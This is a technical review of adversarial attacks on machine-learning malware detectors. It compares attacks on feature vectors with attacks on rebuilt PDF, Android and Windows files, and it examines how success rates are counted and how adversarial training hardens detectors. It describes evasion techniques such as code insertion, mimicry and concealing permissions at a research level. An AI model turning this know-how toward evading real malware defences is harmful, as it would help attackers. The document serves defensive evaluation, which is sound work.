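An attack usually makes several changes to each file, so small risks add up. If each change preserves function 98% of the time, and failures are independent, ten changes leave about 82% of programs working. Failures may instead cluster in the same fragile files, in which case more programs would survive. Testing changes one at a time doesn't show how many programs still work after all of them, so researchers still have to test the finished files.

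The failures in *PhantomCall* are another example of a hidden assumption. Some malware keeps data at the end of its own file and reads it from a fixed position. The attack left the original code almost unchanged and the data intact, but it moved the data. Of the 54 files that behaved too differently after attacks on two of the three detectors, 52 had such data and apparently read it from the wrong place.

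### One experiment, three success rates

A broken file's effect on a study's main result depends on how the researchers count it. Suppose they start with 1,000 malicious files, and the detector flags 950. Their software alters 900 of those 950 and fails on the other 50. Of the 900 altered files, 700 evade the detector, and 490 of those 700 still work.

| Reported rate | Calculation | What it measures |
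|---|---|---|
| 77.8% | 700 of 900 | Altered files that evade, working or not |
| 54.4% | 490 of 900 | Altered files that evade and still work |
| 51.6% | 490 of 950 | Detected malware for which the attack produced a working, evasive file |

All three rates are correct, but 77.8% is a poor measure of the threat because 210 of the 700 evasive files are broken. The 51.6% rate counts the 50 failed conversions as failed attacks, while the 54.4% rate excludes them. An attacker who had only this software would get a working, evasive file for 51.6% of the detected malware. Someone who wants to know how robust the detector is may prefer 54.4%, because a bug in the conversion software isn't evidence of a robust detector. But using that rate means assuming the 50 files would have evaded about as often as the rest.

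All of these calculations should exclude the 50 files that the detector missed from the start, because including them would count the detector's ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. For this reason, Anderson and colleagues included only files that the detector had originally flagged.

Researchers rarely test every file. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) describes running each one in a sandbox as inefficient and unrealistic. If the researchers in the example tested a random 100 of the 700 evasive files and found that 70 worked, the share of all 700 that work could plausibly be from about 60% to 78%. The lowest of the three rates would then be between about 44% and 58%.

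The sample must come from the evasive files. If all 200 altered files that failed to evade still work, then 690 of the 900 altered files work, or 76.7%. Multiplying 76.7% by the 77.8% that evade gives 59.7% instead of the correct 54.4%, because the evasive files in this example are more likely to be broken.

Scano and colleagues restated AdvDroidZero's results by multiplying its success rates by an average functional rate, which lowered its success rate against DREBIN from 84% to an estimated 48%. They used the same functional rate for every detector, although the results in *PhantomCall* suggest that the rate can differ between detectors. The estimate may also be too high. Only 66 of 100 AdvDroidZero apps passed the installation test, yet 42 of the 50 apps in the later tests ran without fatal errors, so most of those 50 were probably among the 66. If the 84% includes apps that could not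 be installed, the share of apps that both evade DREBIN and work would be closer to 31%.

*PhantomCall* reports evasion and function separately. 99.4% of files evaded MalConv at a 1% false positive rate, and 87% of the evasive files tested kept their behaviour. Together, these figures suggest that the attack produces a working, evasive file for about 86% of the malware, provided that the files that showed too little behaviour to test broke no more often than the others.

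### What a study needs to report

A study first needs to state how many files it started with, how it chose them and how many the detector flagged before any change. If it dropped programs that were packed or inactive in the sandbox, its result may not apply to such malware.

A study also needs to count failed conversions, even if it leaves them out of the main figure. Pierazzi and colleagues, for example, left tool errors out of their evasion rate but reported them separately, so a reader can work out the lower rate that counts them as failures.

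To judge a functional test, readers need to know what the researchers recorded, how long and how often they ran each program, what counted as a pass and how many evasive files they tested. Two controls would make the result much easier to interpret. Running the original program again shows how often the test fails an unchanged program. Rebuilding the program without any intended change shows how much damage comes from rebuilding alone, which damaged two of the DroidBreaker apps.

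Finally, a study must report whether it measured evasion on the finished file, because estimates made during the search can be far off. When Scano and colleagues ran the repaired version of Pierazzi and colleagues' attack against DREBIN, the estimate was an average of 5.0 changed features per app, but the finished apps had an average of 20.7. If researchers repair a broken file after it has evaded the detector, they need to test it again, because the repair may change its features.

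A detector that watches a program run can miss a file in one run and catch it in the next, so a study has to test each finished file more than once. Digregorio and colleagues altered malware to evade such a detector and ran the finished files again. With the better of their two strategies and the loosest limit on added calls, 1,018 of 1,571 runs evaded it. A study also has to state whether it counts files or runs, and how many evasive runs make a file a success.

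## The same detectors tested with vectors and with files

Several research groups have attacked the same detector with both altered vectors and altered files, so the gap between the results can be measured directly. The table shows four ways to measure it, where x + δ* is the vector the attack produced and z′ is the program the researchers built from that vector.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
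|---|---|---|
| Difference in attack success rate | The share of samples that evade as vectors, minus the share that evade as files | Whether the same samples evade both times |
| Conversion rate | The share of adversarial vectors for which the researchers can build a working file | Files that don't match their vector but evade anyway |
| Size of η, the side-effect features | The number of features in which φ(z′) differs from x + δ* | Whether those features matter to the detector |
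| Change in score | f(φ(z′)) − f(x + δ*) | Whether the file ends up on the other side of the threshold |

Tests with vectors and with files can have similar success rates but give different results for many programs. Suppose a detector flags 100 malicious programs. Of these, 60 can evade it both as vectors and as files, 20 only as vectors, 10 only as files, and 10 not at all. The success rates are 80% for vectors and 70% for files, a difference of 10 points, but the two tests give different results for 30 programs. If the 10 programs that can't evade the detector either way could do so as files, the success rates would be equal, but the results would differ for 40 programs.

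The number of side-effect features can also be a poor guide to how much they change the score. For a linear detector, side effects change the score by the sum of w_i η_i over all features i. A file with 20 unwanted features, each with a weight of 0.01, scores 0.2 higher than planned, while a file with one unwanted feature of weight 0.8 scores 0.8 higher.

### What has to stay the same

The difference in success rates is a fair measure of the gap only if the two tests differ only in whether each candidate has to be a real program. The detector, samples, threshold, attacker's knowledge and search effort must all be the same.

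An experiment by Šrndić and Laskov shows how much the choice of detector can affect scores. They scored the same altered PDF files with PDFrate and with a local copy trained on other data. The median score was about 18% on the copy and 37% on PDFrate. If they had scored vectors on the copy and files on PDFrate, the 19-point difference would have looked like an effect of turning vectors into files.

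Equal search effort is harder to define, because a file attack may take thousands of times as long as a vector attack to test one candidate. Given the same computing time, the vector attack can try far more candidates, so researchers must choose whether to equalize the time or the number of candidates. This choice matters little if they run both attacks until more searching no longer helps.

Even when the comparison is fair, the difference between the two success rates doesn't explain why some vectors fail as files. A third test can help, in which the attack still changes vectors but is limited to changes that the file-altering software can make. If the success rate is 90% for unrestricted vectors, 70% for restricted vectors and 60% for files, then 20 points of the 30-point gap come from changes that the software cannot make, and the other 10 come from failed builds and unexpected side effects.

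### Intended and actual PDF files

Šrndić and Laskov knew 135 of PDFrate's 202 features, and their software could directly change 68 of them. It translated the recommended values into file content one feature at a time, ignoring dependencies between features. For the PDF whose recommended size was negative, 14 of the 29 feature values they list came out as intended. The table shows some of these values.

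| Feature | Original file | Intended | File built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonts | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| Pages | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| JavaScript markers | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| End-of-object markers | 11 | 918 | 465 |
| Total image pixels | 0 | 0 | 813,898 |
| Relative position of the first form marker | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.007 |

The software could add JavaScript markers but not remove them. The pixel count rose because the attack also required adding images. The form marker did not move, but its relative position changed because the file grew. Across all 100 files, the attacks changed about as many features indirectly as directly.

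This conversion went badly as measured by the size of η, but PDFrate's scores still fell sharply. One of the two attacks dealt with side effects by building 30 versions of each malicious file, each imitating a different benign PDF, and keeping the one that scored lowest on a local classifier. Because it chose among finished files, it could discard those with side effects that raised their scores.

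Another attack worked on vectors but mostly failed on files. PDFrate's designers had tested their detector by giving its most important features random values typical of benign files. Šrndić and Laskov repeated this on a local copy of the classifier, changing up to ten features. Accuracy on vectors fell much as the designers had reported, but on files the attack had some effect when it changed one or two features and was otherwise ineffective.

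This gap has at least two causes. The software could change only five of the ten features, and its changes had side effects that presumably pushed the files towards the malicious class. Šrndić and Laskov write that the side effects pushed the files towards the benign class, but that would have helped the attack.

### Equal success, unequal side effects

Scano and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. They ran three white-box attacks against DREBIN and Sec-SVM, using the same 100 malicious apps. One attack changes individual features in the vector, with no side effects. The other two, DroidBreaker and the repaired version of Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, alter the apps themselves. All three evaded both detectors every time.

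The table shows the average number of changed features. "Expected" is the attack's own estimate before it inserted any code.

| Attack | DREBIN, expected | DREBIN, actual | Sec-SVM, expected | Sec-SVM, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector attack | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| DroidBreaker | – | 1.0 | – | 6.2 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, repaired | 5.0 | 20.7 | 13.3 | 26.6 |

The repaired attack exceeded its estimates on both DREBIN and Sec-SVM. Those estimates already include side effects from the inserted code itself, so the excess comes from other code that the software added to make the insertion work.

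DroidBreaker needed no more changes than the vector attack, so apps can be altered without large side effects. The size of these effects depends on the software that alters the app and the kinds of change it makes. DroidBreaker can hide features as well as add them, while Pierazzi and colleagues' attack only adds them, which probably explains part of the difference in side effects.

The size of η also depends on which features the detector records. Scano and colleagues found that the repaired attack altered an average of about 914 components per app, such as permissions, calls and text strings. The two detectors, which used only 10,000 features in this experiment, registered 21 to 27 changes. A detector with more features might register many more changes in the same apps.

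DroidBreaker and the repaired attack tied in success rate, but the rates include apps that no longer work. More of DroidBreaker's apps passed the functional tests described earlier, so its rate would have been higher than the repaired attack's if only working apps had counted.

### Malware that produces a different vector in each run

Malware can behave differently each time it runs, so a dynamic detector may compute different vectors from the same file. Suppose a program contacts a server and tries again if it gets no answer. An attacker who has recorded one run can calculate which extra system calls would make that run look benign. In the next run, the server may answer at once, so the extra calls appear in different places or not at all.

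Digregorio and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that fooling the final classifier was not enough to evade the whole system. They targeted a recurrent neural network, which reads a program's system calls in order. Their vector attack could only add calls to a recorded sequence. When added calls were limited to 20% of the sequence's length, the attack succeeded on 97.4% of 2,708 malware samples. Over the whole experiment on these samples, it needed 27 added calls on average, and 12 or fewer for half of the samples.

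They then altered the programs themselves, using two strategies. In the first, they ran each program several times and planned the changes for the longest recorded run. In the second, they planned the changes for all the recorded runs together, until the detector classified every one as benign. In both, they aimed well past the threshold to leave room for variation. They ran each altered program five more times and counted the runs that evaded the detector.

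| Limit on added calls | Planned for the longest run | Planned for all recorded runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 249 of 416 (59.9%) | 629 of 723 (87.0%) |
| 20% | 455 of 800 (56.9%) | 837 of 1,120 (74.7%) |
| 120% | 806 of 1,414 (57.0%) | 1,018 of 1,571 (64.8%) |

At the 20% limit, the success rate falls from 97.4% on vectors to 74.7% on files with the better strategy. This 23-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of varying behaviour, because the tests differed in other ways too. The vector test counted samples, while the file test counted runs. The file test also excluded malware with fewer than 15 recorded calls, and it could insert only calls that the program already imported and that the researchers considered safe. On the other hand, the file attacks kept lowering the detector's score after crossing the threshold, while the basic vector attack stopped there. Files built from the basic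 attack's minimal changes might have evaded detection less often.

The better strategy's success rate falls as the limit loosens, although more freedom should help an attacker. Digregorio and colleagues suggest that varying behaviour disrupts larger numbers of added calls more easily. But the number of programs also grew, apparently because the researchers built files only when the search had found a solution within the limit, and the total number of evasive runs rose from 629 to 1,018.

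The highest success rate on files, 99%, came from 72 of 73 runs on about 15 programs. Those runs allowed a very small choice of calls to insert and had a 5% limit on additions. With so few programs, this is much weaker evidence than 99% of a large sample would be.

A rate per run also doesn't show how many programs evade detection reliably. The 64.8% rate could mean that about 65% of the programs always evade and the rest never do. If instead every program had a 64.8% chance of evading in each run, and runs were independent, about 11% would evade in all five runs and more than 99% would evade at least once.

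Digregorio and colleagues also tested the altered programs on a second network that the attack had not used. Between 47% and 63% of runs evaded it, depending on the strategy and threshold. Comparing these rates with the 97.4% on vectors would mix the effect of building files with the effect of changing detectors. These thresholds gave false positive rates of 10% to 32.5%, because the second network had missed the original malware at its recommended threshold.

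### A success rate that counts only rebuilt files

*Q-MALDetect* (El Maouaki, Izen and colleagues, 2026) studies a detector for Linux programs. The detector treats the first 50,176 bytes of a file as a square greyscale image and classifies it with a neural network that includes a small simulated quantum circuit. The researchers set aside 100 malicious files for attacks.

Three vector attacks succeeded on 42.3%, 52.3% and 78.7% of the malware that the detector had initially caught. The strongest combined the other two and could change each value by up to twice as much. Two file attacks, which inserted instructions that do nothing, had success rates of 32.9% and 29.8%. These are conditional rates, because they count only files that the software managed to rebuild with a valid structure:

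conditional rate = rebuilt files that evade / files successfully rebuilt

Such a rate leaves out files that the software failed to rebuild. El Maouaki and colleagues don't report what share it rebuilt, so readers can't calculate the rate for all initially detected malware, which could be no higher than the conditional rate in this experiment. The condition for counting a file also concerns its structure more than its behaviour. The researchers ran some rebuilt benign programs, but for the malware they relied on the argument that the inserted instructions have no effect.

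They warn that the vector and file rates are not directly comparable, partly because their denominators differ. The attacks also change bytes by different amounts. The two weaker vector attacks could change each byte by at most about 2.5 on its scale of 0 to 255. Inserting an instruction into a file shifts the content after it, so the value at a given position can change from 0 to 255. The altered files therefore far exceed that limit, and the vector success rate is not an upper bound on the success rate of file attacks.

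A defence by El Maouaki and colleagues shows how misleading the difference between results on vectors and on files can be. It places an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, in front of the detector.

| Attack | Without autoencoder | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest vector attack | 78.7% | 50.7% |
| File attack, random choice of instructions | 32.9% | 39.7% |
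| File attack, learned choice of instructions | 29.8% | 37.2% |

With the autoencoder, the gap between the strongest vector attack and the stronger file attack shrank from 45.8 to 11.0 points, but evasion with files rose by about seven points. A smaller gap therefore doesn't mean a more robust detector. The rise in evasion is modest for an experiment with 100 malicious files and three training runs, and it could partly reflect differences in which files the software rebuilt. Still, the autoencoder would have looked like a clear improvement if the detector had been tested only with vectors.

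### The 2025 Android competition

The Robust Android Malware Detection Competition tested detectors on both vectors and apps, with three separate tracks for vector attacks, file attacks and changes in apps over time. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organised it as part of ELSA, a European project on safe and secure AI. It took place at the SaTML conference in April 2025, according to *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, an announcement by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Entrants trained their own detectors, evaluated them with the organisers' code and submitted the results.

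Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. In the vector and file tracks, the test set contained 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. A detector qualified only if it flagged at most 1% of the benign apps.

Both attacks used genetic algorithms guided by the detector's score. In the vector track, the attacker knew the DREBIN features and could change up to 25, 50 or 100 of them, adding any feature but removing only certain kinds. In the file track, the attacker didn't know the features. The attack added components found in benign apps or disguised the malware's existing components, using only changes that the software could apply without a build error. The attacker could change at most 100 features.

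Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report results for both tracks. Their detector, DeepTrust, won the vector track, and they also tested it in the file track, where it was not an official entrant. The table shows the share of all 1,250 malicious apps that each detector caught. SVM-CB is a linear detector that limits the weights of features whose usefulness changes over time. C-PCT is a neural network designed to keep its earlier correct answers when developers update it. The last column gives the difference in attack success rate with a limit of 100, as a share of the malware caught before the attack. These figures rest on the assumption that malware the detector missed at first stays undetected.

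| Detector | No attack | Vectors, 25 | Vectors, 50 | Vectors, 100 | Files, 100 | Gap in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 4.9 points |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 3.4 points |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% | 8.3 points |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% | 60.1 points |
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% | 73.7 points |

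File attacks cut the number of apps DREBIN detected from 966 (77%) to 47 (4%) but barely affected DeepTrust, which went from 979 to 971. The vector attack with 100 changes left DeepTrust detecting only 249 apps.

The vector track would have been a good guide to the danger from files for the three linear detectors, but not for the two neural designs. C-PCT ranked second to last under the strongest vector attack but second best against files. Using a smaller vector budget does not consistently reproduce the file attack's effect either. Against Sec-SVM, the file attack did about as much damage as a vector attack with between 25 and 50 changes, but against each of the other four detectors it did less damage than a vector attack with 25.

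These gaps can't be attributed solely to having to build real apps, because what the attacker knew and could change also differed between the tracks. Search effort probably differed too. Each candidate in the file track required building a new app and extracting its features, which Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe as computationally intensive. They don't state how many rounds either search ran.

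File-track entrants could also choose their own features, so a detector might differ between the tracks. DREBIN, SVM-CB, Sec-SVM and DeepTrust were probably the same models in both tracks, because their detection and false positive rates before the attack were exactly the same. The fifth detector, C-PCT, initially detected 59.6% of malware in the vector track and 59.2% in the file track, so the detector may have changed slightly.

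Letting detectors use any features also makes the limit of 100 ambiguous. The file attack works with a list of changes to the app, and one change can alter several features or none, depending on what the detector records. The limit may therefore apply to changes in the app instead of changes in the detector's vector, in which case 100 would not mean the same thing in the two tracks.

### Did the file attack adapt to DeepTrust?

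The file attack adapted to each detector in that it used the detector's own score to decide which changes to keep. But Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe the same method and the same kinds of change for every detector, and nothing designed specifically for DeepTrust.

This matters because DeepTrust's design can interfere with the search. It contains two neural networks but returns only one network's score. If the first network's score is at least 0.78, DeepTrust returns it. Otherwise, it uses the second network and an anomaly detector to decide which score to return. An app counts as malicious if the returned score is at least 0.5.

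Suppose an app scores 0.80 on the first network and 0.95 on the second. The attack finds a change that lowers the first score to 0.75 and leaves the second unchanged. This is progress, because an app can't evade DeepTrust until the first score is below 0.78. But DeepTrust now returns 0.95 instead of 0.80, so a search that favours low scores may discard the change and fail even if an evasive app exists. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues present this disruption of step-by-step attacks as a strength of the design. It is an obstacle to an attacker who sees only the returned score, but it may not stop one who knows how the parts are combined.

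The vector results show that the obstacle isn't enough on its own to prevent evasion. With 100 changes allowed, a similar search evaded DeepTrust with about 75% of the malware that DeepTrust had initially caught. The file attack may have failed because its changes were too limited to evade both networks, because it stopped too early, or because the score guided the search poorly. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

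Two further experiments would help explain these results. The first would test DeepTrust's first network alone in the file track. If it did nearly as well as DeepTrust, switching between networks could not be the main reason for DeepTrust's result. In the vector track, the first network detected 12.4% of malware after 100 changes, compared with DeepTrust's 19.9%, but it would not have qualified because it flagged 1.7% of benign apps. The second experiment would limit the vector attack to the changes available to the file attack and give it the same number of candidates. If the vector attack still evaded DeepTrust far more often than the file attack did, restrictions on the available changes could not explain most of the 73.7-point gap.

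## Defences trained on one kind of example and tested on the other

Altered vectors may help defend a detector even when they poorly predict which programs evade it. Hardening means training a detector on adversarial examples, labelled as malware, so that it recognises them. This requires many examples, and vectors are much easier to produce than working files. If training on vectors also protected a detector against altered files, developers could harden detectors with much less work, even if many of the vectors matched no real program.

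Tong and colleagues proposed a test of this idea in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2019). They consider a vector attack a valid stand-in for a real attack if a detector hardened with the vector attack resists the real one.

### The retraining gap

In this test, the researchers harden two copies of the same detector, one with a file attack and the other with a vector attack. In each round, they attack malicious training samples, add the resulting vectors to the training data and retrain. With the file attack, these vectors come from altered files. They stop when the attack finds no new evasions, or after a fixed number of rounds. They then test both copies against the file attack, using malware kept out of training.

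Let R(h) be the evasion robustness of detector h, the share of tested malware for which the file attack fails to evade it. The retraining gap is

gap = R(h_file) − R(h_vector)

A gap near zero means that training on vectors worked about as well as training on files. Both may have worked badly, so a study also needs to report the robustness of a detector trained on neither. The comparison favours file training, because h_file was trained on the attack used in the test.

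### Four PDF detectors

Tong and colleagues used EvadeML, the random search over altered PDFs, as the real attack. They generated training files from 40 malicious PDFs and tested on 100 others. Their vector attack looks for the vector x that minimises

f(x) + λ c(x_M, x)

where f is the malicious score, x_M is the vector of the original malware, c is the size of the change and λ determines how heavily size counts. The search adjusts one randomly chosen feature at a time until no single change helps, then starts again from another random point. Nothing prevents it from producing a vector that no PDF could have.

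SL2013 has 6,087 path features and is the detector that Xu, Qi and Evans called Hidost when they attacked it with EvadeML. Tong and colleagues use the name Hidost only for a later version, which merges paths with similar meanings and has 961 features. The other two detectors use 135 features from PDFRate, which describe a file's content and metadata. PDFRate-R uses the features' numerical values, and PDFRate-B records only whether each value is zero.

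| Detector | Untreated | Hardened on files | Hardened on vectors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 34 points |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 28 points |
| PDFRate-R | 2% | 96% | 100% | −4 points |
| PDFRate-B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The 2017 version of the paper gave slightly different figures, 60% for SL2013 after vector training and 99% for Hidost after file training. The 16% for untreated SL2013 also differs from the original EvadeML result, in which all 500 files evaded the detector. Tong and colleagues found a flaw in how EvadeML extracted features and corrected it.

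Vector training helped SL2013 and Hidost a good deal, but it left many more files able to evade than file training did. It gained 46 points on SL2013 and 68 on Hidost, while file training gained 80 and 96. With only 100 test files, SL2013's 34-point gap could be off by about 10 points in either direction, so there is no real evidence that it is larger than Hidost's 28-point gap. PDFRate-R's negative gap amounts to four files.

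Training on files was slow. Hardening SL2013 with EvadeML took ten rounds and about six days. The drawback of training on feature vectors was worse performance on unaltered files. For SL2013 and Hidost, this loss appeared mainly at very low false positive rates, where a real detector has to operate.

### Conserved features

The vector attack can erase any feature, including those showing that a PDF contains a script, even though an attacker who needs the script to do harm would have to keep them. A detector trained on these vectors therefore learns to flag files that lack the signs of an attack, which probably explains some of the extra false alarms.

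In the 2017 version, Tong and colleagues tried to discourage such changes by penalising a change to a feature ten times as heavily if that feature was more common in malware than in benign files. Hardening SL2013 with this attack left it with a robustness of 10%, lower than with no hardening. A feature can be typical of malware just because attackers are careless, for example when they leave out the author's name, and such a feature is easy to change.

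The researchers then looked for conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without destroying the malicious behaviour. They removed each object from a malicious PDF in turn and ran the result in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour disappeared, they also tried replacing the object with a benign one. A feature counted as conserved for that file if neither version behaved maliciously. The results sometimes differed across the 40 training files, so they dropped a feature if it was non-conserved in at least three times as many files as it was conserved in.

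This left 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features, 7 of Hidost's 961 and 4 of PDFRate-B's 135. The procedure works only for yes/no features, so it doesn't apply to PDFRate-R. The refined vector attack solves the same problem as before with one extra rule:

x_i = x_M,i for every conserved feature i

Fixing these few features raised SL2013's robustness after vector training from 62% to 87%, and Hidost's from 70% to 100%. The gaps shrank to 9 and −2 points, respectively. PDFRate-B's robustness was already 100%, but it made fewer errors on unaltered files with the features fixed.

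Robustness depends on which features are fixed. Half of SL2013's conserved features concern JavaScript, and an expert might have fixed only those. Doing so raised SL2013's robustness to 100%, but Hidost's was only 53%, lower than with no features fixed. Tong and colleagues have no general rule for predicting which choice will work. The method also still requires some work with real files, because sandbox runs identify the conserved features.

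A detector could instead use the conserved features alone. A version of SL2013 with just those eight features resisted EvadeML on all 100 test files, but it was impractical because it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of 4%. When standard statistical selection chose eight features for a linear model, only three were conserved ones, and EvadeML evaded the model easily.

### A different file attack can reverse the gap

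Tong and colleagues next tested the file-hardened detectors against attacks not used in training. Mimicry+ is a stronger version of Šrndić and Laskov's attack, which makes a malicious PDF resemble a benign one. Reverse Mimicry puts malicious content into a benign PDF. A third attack exploits a bug in the software that extracts PDFRate's features. The table gives robustness figures from Tong and colleagues' conference slides.

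| Test attack | Detector | Hardened on EvadeML files | Hardened on vectors | Vectors with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry+ | PDFRate-R | 6% | 100% | – |
| Mimicry+ | PDFRate-B | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse Mimicry | PDFRate-R | 32% | 100% | – |
| Reverse Mimicry | PDFRate-B | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Reverse Mimicry | Structure-based detector | 28% | 47% | 97% |
| Extraction bug | PDFRate-R | 30% | 100% | – |

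For PDFRate-R, the gap is −4 points when the test is EvadeML and −94 points when it is Mimicry+. EvadeML's files expose only the weak points that its search reaches. The vector attack can change any feature, so it probably exposes more of them, including some that other file attacks use.

Part of the vector-hardened PDFRate-R's advantage may come from flagging more files in general, since it did worse on unaltered files. Holding the conserved features fixed largely avoids this problem for PDFRate-B, whose robustness remained at or near 100%.

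Tong and colleagues also report that detectors hardened on files had a robustness of 0% against MalGAN in most cases, while those hardened on vectors with conserved features held fixed resisted it every time. This is weaker evidence about files, because MalGAN only adds features to vectors and doesn't produce files. The researchers count it as a real attack because, they argue, its additions would be easy to make in a real file.

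### Android detectors and fixed changes

Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, applied the same test to Android. They hardened DREBIN's linear model, a neural network using DREBIN's features, and MaMaDroid, a detector that records how likely code in one part of an app is to call code in another. As in the PDF study, they used 40 malicious apps to generate training examples and 100 for the test.

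They tried two vector attacks, a version of Tong and colleagues' search and one that adds random noise. The table shows the better result.

| Detector | What the file attack does | Untreated | Hardened on files | Hardened on vectors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Conceals suspicious calls and strings | 65% | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| DREBIN | Encrypts text strings | 80% | 92% | 85% | 7 points |
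| DREBIN | Conceals permission requests | 42% | 88% | 55% | 33 points |
| Neural network | Conceals suspicious calls and strings | 77% | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Neural network | Encrypts text strings | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0 points |
| Neural network | Conceals permission requests | 61% | 88% | 62% | 26 points |
| MaMaDroid | Moves code at random | 0% | 77% | 0% | 77 points |
| MaMaDroid | Moves code, guided by statistics | 0% | 96% | 0% | 96 points |

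The gap of up to 96% reported in the abstract comes from a single attack on MaMaDroid. Elsewhere the gap was often small, though this was not always a good sign. For example, encrypting strings may not change any feature that DREBIN records, so the model had little to learn from either kind of training. The gap was larger when the attack hid permission requests, which carry a lot of weight in DREBIN's score. Training on the worse of the two vector attacks lowered the neural network's robustness to this change from 61% to 50%.

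MaMaDroid's features are probabilities, and moving code shifts probability from some features to others. The vector search changed features separately, in steps of 0.01. But the probabilities of all calls from one part of an app must add up to 1, so raising one alone gives a vector that no app can have. Berger and colleagues conclude that vector attacks cannot imitate the movement of code, but their experiment shows only that two simple vector attacks did not. Neither attack moved probability between features while keeping the totals fixed.

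The file attacks in this study also make the same kind of change whatever the detector's score, so a file-hardened detector only has to recognise changes of a kind it was trained on. The PDF study used a harder test, in which EvadeML searched each hardened detector for new weaknesses.

Berger and colleagues also trained detectors on one file attack and tested them with another. Training MaMaDroid on either of the two attacks that move code protected it equally well against both. The neural network did less well when the training and test attacks changed different parts of the app. Training it on encrypted strings lowered its robustness to concealed permissions by 7 points. As with the PDFs, training on real files gave no general protection.

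### Direction and size

Dyrmishi and colleagues hardened their random forest detector for Windows malware by training it on 1,500 examples from each of several attacks, then tested it against AIMED, an attack that modifies program files.

| Training examples added | Robustness to AIMED |
|---|---|
| None | 76.25% |
| PGD vectors | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 vectors, rules switched off | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 vectors, rules switched on | 75.75% |
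| AIMED files | 95.24% |

Vector training had almost no effect, leaving a gap of about 18 points for PGD. Using 6,000 vectors instead of 1,500 didn't help.

The result for botnet traffic, which comes from networks of infected computers, was the opposite. On three datasets, detectors with no defence had a robustness of 0%, 71% and 85% against an attack called FENCE. After training on PGD vectors, all three reached 100%, the same as after training on FENCE's own examples, even though none of the PGD vectors satisfied the rules of network traffic.

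But FENCE is a vector attack with rules about traffic built in. Dyrmishi and colleagues consider it realistic because its vectors can in principle be turned back into traffic, though they generated no traffic from them. The botnet result shows that training on impossible vectors can protect against plausible ones. Unlike the Windows result, it doesn't measure protection against altered objects.

To explain the difference, they compared how the attacks move a sample through the feature space. Cosine similarity measures whether two attacks move it in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. For size, they defined

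aggressiveness = D(x, x′) / D(x, x_n)

where D is distance, x is the original vector, x′ is the altered one and x_n is the nearest sample of the target class that the detector classifies correctly. A value of 0.1 means that the attack moved the sample a tenth of the way to the nearest such benign sample, measured by distance alone.

| Comparison | Cosine similarity | Average aggressiveness, PGD | Average aggressiveness, test attack |
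|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic, three datasets | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

In the botnet data, the two attacks moved samples in nearly the same direction, and both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port. For Windows malware, PGD changed nearly every feature slightly, while AIMED made much larger changes in a different direction, many of them to features for imported functions. MoEvA2 almost always changed only the byte frequencies, where its rules were easiest to satisfy. This may be why its vectors were not useful even though they obeyed the rules.

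This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test Windows vectors that matched AIMED in direction alone or size alone, so the evidence doesn't separate the effects of the two. The PGD vectors also came from the substitute neural network, which could have made them less useful for hardening the random forest.

The average of 42.26 may also be misleading. The published table lists an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 629 for MoEvA2, a combination that is impossible for about 1,500 non-negative values. The 629 probably belongs to AIMED, whose listed standard deviation is 0. If so, a few extreme files account for much of AIMED's average.

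### Vectors that follow learned rules

*Level Up with ML Vulnerability Identification* also used its learned rules about Android features to harden a detector. Training on a wide variety of feature vectors that obeyed the rules improved the detector's robustness by 77.9% against file changes not used in training, and was up to 70 times faster than training on altered apps.

The learned rules admit some impossible vectors, so some of the training vectors were unrealisable, but they were close enough to real changes to be useful. Together with the PDF study, this suggests that having the right constraints matters more for a vector attack than having a complete set. SL2013 improved by 25 points when the researchers fixed eight features, while MoEvA2's rules about Windows files made no real difference.

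### Rubik: the same training in different settings

Each of these studies covers a few combinations of detector and attack. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) varied the combinations systematically in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*. Their framework, Rubik, revised in November 2025, controls the data, features, model and training settings. They trained more than 1,000 Android detectors over six months and estimate that testing every combination would have required about 27,000.

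They compared DREBIN's features, which are numerous and mostly zero, with a smaller and denser set called RAMDA. The models were a neural network, a linear model and a decision tree. They used PGD and JSMA, the image attack that Grosse and colleagues adapted to Android, for training on vectors. They used Pierazzi and colleagues' white-box attack and EvadeDroid, which works without knowledge of the detector, for realistic examples.

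The table shows how many percentage points of robustness each kind of training added. In the last column, the detector was trained and tested on the same realistic attack.

| Model and features | Test attack | PGD vectors | JSMA vectors | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, DREBIN | White-box | 32.6 | 59.3 | 63.6 |
| Neural network, DREBIN | EvadeDroid | 29.6 | 50.9 | 17.7 |
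| Neural network, RAMDA | White-box | 45.7 | 47.8 | 63.2 |
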